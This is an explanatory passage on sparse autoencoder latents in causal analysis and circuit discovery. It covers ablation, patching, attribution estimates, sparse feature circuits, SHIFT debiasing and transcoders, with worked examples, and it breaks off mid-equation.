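# Sparse autoencoder latents in causal analysis and circuit discovery

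## What is a latent, and what does it mean to say that it causes something?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units, or latents. When the larger network is a language model, many latents respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code, or words that start with S. Researchers edit a latent while the model runs to find out whether it affects the output. They also link latents into circuits, which are meant to show how the model arrived at an answer. Both practices treat latents as causes. Calling a latent a cause can mean several things, and evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

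### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector, and the model uses the final version to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The activation vector, written $h$ below, is the vector at a chosen point in this process.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. It is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, and each layer takes a linear projection of it as input. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but far more neurons write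 to it. The MLP in each layer (the part that works on one token at a time) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would give a model with identical behaviour. But a nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Often it responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

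The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, every direction that overlaps with its direction looks slightly active too. If each concept is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

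Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five properties of its input, some more important than others, into two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general regime as one with far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than patterns of active concepts.

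How far this carries over to large models is less certain. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the hypothesis but wrote that it "isn't that tested". Neurons can also come to respond to unrelated properties without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron that helps predict the next token when exactly one of four equally likely properties is present. Firing for two unrelated properties gives a lower prediction loss (ln 2, about 0.7) than firing for only one (¾ ln 3, about 0.8), so training favours firing for two.

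### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to learn the set. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes an activation $z_i$ for each latent $i$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $c_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

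$$\hat h = b + Dz = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The column $d_i$ of the matrix $D$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds when it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild is the error term, $e = h - \hat h$. All the latents of one SAE together form its dictionary. (Much of the literature calls latents "features", and uses the same word for the concepts they are supposed to match.)

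Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each latent's activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the SAE could make the penalty almost zero by making $z_i$ tiny and $d_i$ huge, without becoming any sparser. The penalty also causes shrinkage, in which the SAE underestimates the activations it keeps. Newer designs avoid penalizing the size of activations. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents per token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn an activation threshold.

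Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

A dictionary of three latents in a two-dimensional space is enough to follow the arithmetic. Give the latents these labels and decoder directions:

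- latent 1, "starts with S": $d_1 = (1, 0)$
- latent 2, "names an animal": $d_2 = (0, 1)$
- latent 3, "is a number": $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$

Let each latent's encoder vector equal its decoder direction, with an offset of −1, and let $b = 0$. Suppose the word "seal" produces $h = (4, 2)$. Latent 1 gets $4 - 1 = 3$ and latent 2 gets $2 - 1 = 1$. Latent 3 gets $-2.4 - 1.6 - 1 = -5$, which ReLU turns into 0. This gives $z = (3, 1, 0)$, the reconstruction $\hat h = (3, 1)$, and the error term $e = (1, 1)$. Although the right two latents are active, the squared length of the error term is still a tenth of that of $h$.

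### Ablation, patching and steering

To test whether a latent matters, a researcher changes it, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and compares some measure of the output before and after. There are three common ways to make the change. Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset. Patching sets it to the value that it takes on another input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how far a patch from one to the other moves the model's preference between "is" and "are". Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to $h$, whether or not the latent was active. (Templeton and colleagues used a close relative, clamping, which holds the latent at a chosen value.)

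A question of bookkeeping decides whether the result means anything. The edit turns $z$ into $z'$, and the obvious next step is to decode $z'$ and put $b + Dz'$ in place of $h$. But this throws away the error term along with making the edit. The remedy, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, set out in a survey of 138 studies, is to add the error back:

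$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

The reconstruction cancels out on the right-hand side, so the edit adds only the change in the latent times its decoder direction to the model's own activation.

In the "seal" example, suppose the model's score for the answer "S" is the first coordinate of the activation, so the unedited score is 4.

| Edit | Activation, error kept | Score | Activation, error dropped | Score |
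|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 4 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Ablate "starts with S" | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Ablate "names an animal" | (4, 1) | 4 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Patch "starts with S" to 1, its value on another word | (2, 2) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Steer by 5 along "is a number" | (1, −2) | 1 | (0, −3) | 0 |

With the error left out, the score falls by 1 before any edit. The same 1-point loss appears in every row, so the animal latent seems to have an effect even though it has no bearing on spelling in this model. Someone who compared only the original and final scores would report that ablating "starts with S" lowers the score by 4 points, when the latent accounts for only 3. In this example, one could subtract the loss afterwards because the score is linear. A real model has many nonlinear layers after the edit, so the effects of the missing error and the edit do not simply add up. Lamsiyah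 and colleagues recommend a null edit, $z' = z$, as a check, which must return exactly the original activation when the error is kept. The last row of the table shows an effect of superposition, since steering towards "is a number" lowers the score for "S" only because the two directions overlap.

In real models, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct matters. Marks and colleagues measured these errors at 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper, reported that much of the error can be predicted from the activations, so it is not just noise, and that one part of it stays constant as SAEs grow at a fixed sparsity.

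Even with the error term kept, ablating a latent can underestimate a concept's effect, because any part of the concept that is in the error stays in place. A large edit can also push the activation to a point that no text would produce, where the model's response may be little evidence of how it normally works.

### Three claims about one latent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a "starts with S" latent, number 6510 in an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They prompted the model with lines of the form "dog has the first letter:" and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Calling latent 6510 "the starts-with-S latent" could mean any of three things.

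The firing claim is that the latent is active on words that start with S and inactive on others. As a classifier, latent 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The editing claim is that turning the latent down makes the model less likely to answer "S", and turning it up makes that answer more likely. The use claim is that the unedited model uses the latent's direction to produce its answer, that is, earlier layers write the direction when the word starts with S, and later layers read it and produce the letter.

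These are three different claims rather than three strengths of the same claim, and one can be true when another is false. The following example adapts one by Lamsiyah and colleagues, using S-words in place of their abstract inputs. Suppose a model's activation is $(2, 0, 1)$ on "sun" and $(0, 0, 0)$ on "dog", and its score for "S" is the second coordinate plus the third. Then "sun" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.

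Suppose a latent has decoder direction $(1, 0, 0)$. It fires at 2 on "sun" and not at all on "dog", so the firing claim holds. Ablating it on "sun" gives $(0, 0, 1)$, and the score is still 1. The model carries the information in its first coordinate, but nothing later depends on it. SAE training does nothing to prevent such latents, because its objective includes only terms for reconstruction and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues point out that training doesn't use a direction's effects on the output, so those effects can serve as an independent check.

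Now take a latent with direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. It fires at $\sqrt 2$ on "sun" and at 0 on "dog". Patching the "sun" value into "dog" gives $(1, 1, 0)$, and the score rises from 0 to 1, exactly the score of "sun". Ablating the latent on "sun" gives $(1, -1, 1)$, and the score falls to 0. This latent passes the firing test and both editing tests. Yet in the unedited model the score for "sun" comes entirely from the third coordinate, which neither edit touched. The patch picked up its signal from the first coordinate, which the model ignores, and delivered it through the second, which is zero on both words until somebody intervenes. The intervention was a genuine cause of the new output, by a route that the model does not take. Patching the coordinates one at a time exposes the trick: the first and the second each leave "dog" at 0, and only the third raises it to 1. (The argument goes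 back to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. The numbers illustrate a possibility and do not measure how often trained SAEs fall into it.)

Experiments on real latents have mostly gone no further than the editing claim. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. They noted that this showed only what the latent responded to, and then clamped it. At three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that working code would have produced. This is good evidence for both the firing and the editing claim, though at activation values well outside the usual range. On the use claim, the paper lists as a limitation the lack of rigorous methods for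 telling whether latents faithfully capture the model's computations. Eight months earlier, Bricken and colleagues had left open whether models are in any deep sense composed of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact.

A failed edit needs to be interpreted as carefully as a successful one. If two pathways both carry the first letter to the output, ablating a latent on one of them may change nothing, even though the model uses that latent. Ablation also has no effect where a latent is already zero. Latent 6510 does not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell, because a latent for that particular word supplies the S direction instead. Chanin and colleagues named this failure absorption.

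## How is a circuit of latents found?

Researchers can edit a latent by hand when they already suspect that it matters, but finding a circuit requires a search. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, one on the token embeddings and three on each of the six layers (for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Together these SAEs have about 620,000 latents. Any of them could matter at any token of a prompt, and a circuit also has to include the connections between them. Running the model once for every candidate is impractical even at this size. Their 2024 method, sparse feature circuits, instead estimates each candidate's effect from gradients. Several later groups have adapted the method or tried to reduce the compute it needs.

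### Building the graph

At each site, the method writes the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus the error term:

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

This leaves the model's output unchanged, but the latents are now variables in the computation, so one can set them to other values or take derivatives with respect to them. Each latent at each token position becomes a node in a graph, as does each error term, although an error term is a vector and a latent's activation is a single number.

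The researcher then needs a behaviour to explain. This means choosing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, along with a measure $m$ of the output that the difference should move. For subject-verb agreement, a pair might be "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt), with

$$m = \log P(\text{“are”}) - \log P(\text{“is”})$$

Marks and colleagues used four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject ("The parents"). In the others, the verb is inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

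The choice of prompt pairs limits what the circuit can contain. If a latent has the same activation on both prompts, swapping one value for the other has zero effect. A latent that signals "a verb comes next" would be excluded this way, even if the model could not produce any verb without it. When a prompt has no natural partner, the method sets each node to zero instead of patching it.

### Estimating the effect of a node

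The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the node takes its value from the patch prompt and the model recomputes everything downstream:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" marks an intervention: somebody sets $a$ to that value, whatever the earlier layers computed. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a straight-line estimate, the slope of $m$ at the clean value times the size of the change:

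$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. By the chain rule, the slope for a latent is $\nabla_h m \cdot d_i$, so the estimate is the change in the latent's activation times the sensitivity of $m$ to the latent's decoder direction.

Marks and colleagues freeze the error term $h - \hat h$ when they differentiate with respect to latents. If the error could vary, any change in a latent would change $\hat h$ and the error by equal and opposite amounts, so every latent would get a gradient of zero. They separately let gradients pass through each SAE unchanged to earlier layers.

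A straight line is a poor guide to a curve. Integrated gradients, a more expensive estimate, averages the slope over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\alpha$ runs over $0, \frac1N, \dots, \frac{N-1}{N}$, with $N = 10$ in the experiments. The method can't process two nodes in parallel when one is downstream of the other, so the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model as well as with $N$.

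Take a latent labelled "plural subject" that has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". Suppose that, on the clean prompt, the rest of the model turns its activation $a$ into

$$m(a) = -1 + 0.5a + 0.5a^2$$

On the clean prompt $m$ is −1, so the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Patching the latent to 2 raises $m$ to 2, so "are" becomes more probable, and the true indirect effect is 3. The slope is $0.5 + a$, which is 0.5 at the clean value, so attribution patching estimates $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Integrated gradients averages the slopes at 2, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2, which gives 1.6, so its estimate is $1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$. If the clean slope had been zero, as happens when a later ReLU is off, attribution patching would have estimated an effect of 0 and missed the latent.

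Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with real patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate for most latents and error terms but underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. With $\delta$ for the change in the node and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, they split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

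$$\mathrm{IE} - \widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

The curvature in $H$ comes from everything between the node and the output, so early nodes have the most network contributing to it. Some earlier corrections used only the curvature at the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local value and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting at all.

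They compute the quadratic term directly, which takes one extra backward pass. In the example above, $H = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, so the term is 2. Adding it to the estimate of 1 gives the true effect of 3 exactly, because the example has no higher-order terms. They also divide the magnitude of the term by that of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near or above 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and here the score is 2. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that takes several small steps cut the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on that model. They have not measured how much curvature SAE encoders add, so it is still unknown how much the method improves estimates for circuits of latents.

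Refinements of this kind don't help with latents that matter only in combination, because the indirect effect changes one node while the others start from their clean values. If a later layer responds only when two latents are both active, and both are inactive on the clean prompt, patching either one alone has no effect, so both score zero even with exact patching.

### Edges, averages and thresholds

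An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ gets a score by the same logic. The estimate multiplies the sensitivity of the output to $d$, the sensitivity of $d$ to $u$, and the change in $u$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose the "plural subject" latent feeds a later latent that promotes plural verbs. Each unit of the first latent raises the second by 0.4, and each unit of the second raises $m$ by 1. The edge's score is $1 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, so this connection accounts for most of the node's first-order estimate of 1.

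Edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction. A latent in one layer's stream can affect the next layer's stream because the model carries the vector forward, or because an attention or MLP component takes it as input and adds something new. Those components have their own nodes and edges, so Marks and colleagues subtract the effects that pass through them from the direct edge.

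Each score so far is for one pair of prompts. When all prompts follow a template, the method averages each node's score over the examples and treats the same latent at two positions as two nodes. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond from one passage to the next, so the method sums each latent's effects over all positions before averaging over the examples. It then keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and does the same for edges. For agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, the thresholds in Pythia were 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. For the other two kinds of sentence, they were twice as high. Because the method averages before taking the absolute value, a latent that raises $m$ on half of the examples and lowers it equally on the other half is left out of the circuit.

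### Testing the circuit

A list of high-scoring nodes might still fail to do the job when left on its own. To test this, Marks and colleagues ablate every node outside the circuit $C$ by setting it to its average over the dataset, and compute

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the average score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every node ablated. This is circuit faithfulness. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated one 1 and the circuit alone 2.5, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5. Completeness runs the test the other way round: it is the faithfulness of everything except the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. A high value would mean that the model can still do the task by some route that the circuit leaves out.

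On Pythia-70M, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on agreement, measured on held-out prompts. Neuron circuits found with the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half, though neuron circuits published in 2026 have put that comparison back in question. Marks and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of their paper that the corresponding counts on Gemma-2-2B were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Tests of completeness showed a similar gap. Ablating a few nodes from the circuit destroyed performance, even with every error term left in place, while the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

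These figures leave out the start of the circuit. Early layers mostly handle specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences that produced the circuit, so the early nodes were not expected to carry over. The researchers therefore measured faithfulness in Pythia only from layer 2 on, and in general ignored the first third of the circuit. The result shows that a small set of middle and late nodes can finish the computation when the earlier layers are intact.

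Comparing node counts also favors the latents, because one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation vector. Removing all error nodes sharply lowered the highest faithfulness that any circuit reached. Removing only the attention and MLP errors lowered it less. The quality of the SAEs probably explains much of the difference. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by between 0.24 and 0.58, while replacing one attention or MLP output raised it by at most 0.15.

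### What a circuit looks like

Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, so that it would be small enough for a person to read, and got 86 nodes. They labelled each latent using the text that activates it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others directly promote the matching verb forms. A longer pathway uses latents that detect clause and phrase boundaries, and carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the relative clause, where the model chooses the verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its latents with this one, so the model seems to treat the two constructions in much the same way.

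This is a sensible account of how a model might do the task, but the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance depends on nodes that the diagram omits. The claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance appears to describe the average over the four kinds of sentence, and a circuit of similar size did much worse on this kind. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers again accepted a faithfulness of 0.21, with 223 nodes. The Gemma circuit contains the same two pathways, and also latents that stay active through a whole noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural.

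The labels add further uncertainty. Marks and colleagues recruited annotators from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers and asked them to rate how interpretable units were, from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 33 for randomly chosen neurons, 53 for random latents, and 62 for latents with large effects on subject-verb agreement. Annotators often named the topic of the highlighted text ("politics") and missed its grammar ("plural nouns"), which would lead to a wrong explanation of a circuit about grammar.

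The same procedure can run without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance. Marks and colleagues collected tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and confidently, grouped them by the model's internal activity, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group contained passages where the next word was "to". Its circuit had two separate parts, although the group looked like a single behaviour. One part was for words that can come directly before an infinitive, as in "They were excited to", and the other was for objects that can come before one, as in "They asked us to". Marks and colleagues described evaluating these automatic circuits as an open problem.

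### SHIFT: using the labels

A circuit is more convincing if someone can use the labels of its latents to predict what an edit will do. SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) tests this on a classifier that relies on something it should ignore. A researcher finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, reads the label of each latent, and ablates the ones that look irrelevant to the task. The researcher can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

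Marks and colleagues tried the method on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels didn't distinguish profession from gender. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier's circuit had 67 latents, and a human judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née".

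| Classifier | Profession accuracy, Pythia | Gender accuracy, Pythia | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
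| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

All figures are percentages on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The researchers could not interpret individual neurons, so for the neuron row they used the balanced labels to pick the ones with the largest effect on gender. SHIFT did not have this advantage.

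The labels carried information. A person who chose latents to ablate by reading only their labels did about as well on Pythia as a procedure that could look at the correct answers, while ablating the same number of random latents changed almost nothing. The retraining data still linked gender perfectly to profession, so a classifier with easy access to gender could have relied on it again. It did not, which suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

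Even so, this is evidence about the 55 latents as a group, and a few could have had quite wrong labels without affecting the table. The researchers also added the classifier, so the experiment shows what a linear classifier can read from these latents, but not how Pythia uses them to predict text.

*Bias in Bios* also turned out to be an easy test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reran the Pythia experiment and ablated only the 10 latents from the SAE on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from all 55. Ablating the other 45 and leaving those 10 alone gave 58.5%. An even simpler approach needed no SAE: deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the training text and training a classifier on layer 1 gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, as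 good as SHIFT with retraining. (At layer 4, the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion worked less well, with an overall accuracy of 86.5%.)

So a latent that detects only the word "she" would pass this test just as well as one that represents gender. The post criticizes the dataset, not SHIFT, and proposes harder cases, such as a classifier for deception, where the relevant concept can't be identified from individual words.

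### Since 2024

*SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing dictionaries, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. *SAEBench* (2025) uses several pairs of professions from Bias in Bios and adds Amazon reviews. In place of a human judge, a probe trained on the unwanted signal picks the latents to ablate. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used the same test, gives the score as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

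where the three accuracies belong to the classifier after ablation, the biased classifier and a classifier trained on balanced data. The original Pythia figures would give SHIFT a score of $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86. Ablating only the ten embedding latents would score about 0.76. Automation makes it possible to compare many dictionaries, but it changes the question. The probe needs labels for gender, and the purpose of SHIFT was to do without them. A high score is therefore evidence that a dictionary separates two known concepts, and no longer that a person could have discovered the unwanted one by reading labels. *SAEBench* did check the automatically chosen latents with human and language-model judges, who found that they matched the intended concept well.

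*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) edits the input embedding instead of setting latents to zero. It selects the latents that best encode a protected attribute, such as gender, combines their encoder vectors into a single axis, and removes the embedding's component along that axis. Unlike ablation, this also affects inputs on which the latents are inactive. The paper reports state-of-the-art debiasing, and no loss of performance on the main task when it first interpolates the encoder weights. But the edit doesn't use decoder directions, so its success is better evidence of what the latents detect than of what they write.

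Kharlapenko et al. (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the circuit method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied how the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, which is less about grammar than the earlier tasks were. Their circuits contained latents that detect that a task has been carried out in the examples, and others that make the model carry it out on a new case. The detecting latents affect the executing ones through the attention and MLP components.

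The most radical proposal for cutting the cost drops interventions from the search. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record the activations of latents on many texts and predict each later latent from the earlier ones by linear regression. With $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ for the activations at an earlier and a later site, their method, CircuitLasso, finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

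$$\lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The penalty sets most entries of $A$ to zero, and the nonzero entries become the edges. The method needs one forward pass per text and no backward pass. On small transformers with known circuits, it produced 3.2 wrong or missing edges per circuit, against 3.0 for attribution with integrated gradients, and took a third of the time. Those circuits linked ordinary model components rather than latents, because no comparable set of known circuits exists for latents.

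Yin and colleagues also repeated the SHIFT experiment with latents from a single layer, ranked by how well they predicted the label. This was seven to eight times faster than the original search, and after retraining the results were very close:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, retrained | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
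| Concept bottleneck probe | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The method in the last row does not need an SAE. Marks and colleagues adapted it as a comparison. It classifies a biography by how similar the model's activation is to its activations for twenty words such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT beat this method by more than 20 points on Pythia but has no advantage on the largest model, which is another reason to draw few conclusions from this task.

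Regression finds correlations, but two latents can be correlated without one affecting the other. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues traced circuits for judging whether sentences are grammatical. One edge ran from a "hunger/thirst" latent in layer 11 to a latent for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They called this edge spurious and suggested that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. They also warned against reading edge weights as exact causal effects. Testing whether an edge is real requires an intervention, in which researchers patch the earlier latent, let the model recompute, and check whether the later latent changes.

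## How do transcoders trace one latent's effect on another?

Patching an earlier latent can show that a later one depends on it, but the result holds for one prompt and doesn't show how the effect reached the later latent. The effect is hard to trace through the MLPs between them. Each MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, so a latent's effect on the neuron depends on whatever else is in the activation. Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$ and a latent contributes 2 to $x$. If everything else contributes 0, the neuron is off with or without the latent. If everything else contributes 3, removing the latent lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 0.

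Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, so connecting two latents across an MLP can mean accounting for an infeasible number of neurons, each a nonlinear function. The gradients that Marks and colleagues used avoid this work, but they describe the connection on only one input. Averaging them over many inputs gives a general picture but no longer shows how much the connection matters on any particular input.

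### Replacing the MLP

Dunefsky and colleagues proposed to swap the MLP for a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input $x$. It has the same form as an SAE and differs only in its training target. With $z$ for the activations of its latents and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ for its output, training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

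Each transcoder latent reads from the residual stream before the MLP and writes to it afterwards, so it performs part of the MLP's computation. This computation is still nonlinear, but each latent has a single ReLU of its own.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of a latent $s$ on a latent $t$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot w_t)$$

where $d_s$ is the decoder direction of $s$ and $w_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The dot product never changes once training is over. Only $z_s$ depends on the prompt. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a latent of interest, look for the earlier latents that contribute most to it, and repeat the step for each of those.

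Using transcoders instead of SAEs does not appear to make latents harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 random SAE latents. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity.

### Cross-layer transcoders

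In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed this idea into the method most later work has followed. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

The first change deals with repetition. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep rewriting older information to keep it from becoming too small relative to newer information. With one transcoder per layer, this rewriting shows up as a chain of near-identical latents. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen.

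A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ for the encoder and decoder matrices, it computes

$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

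JumpReLU passes on values above a learned threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, z_i^\ell\big)$$

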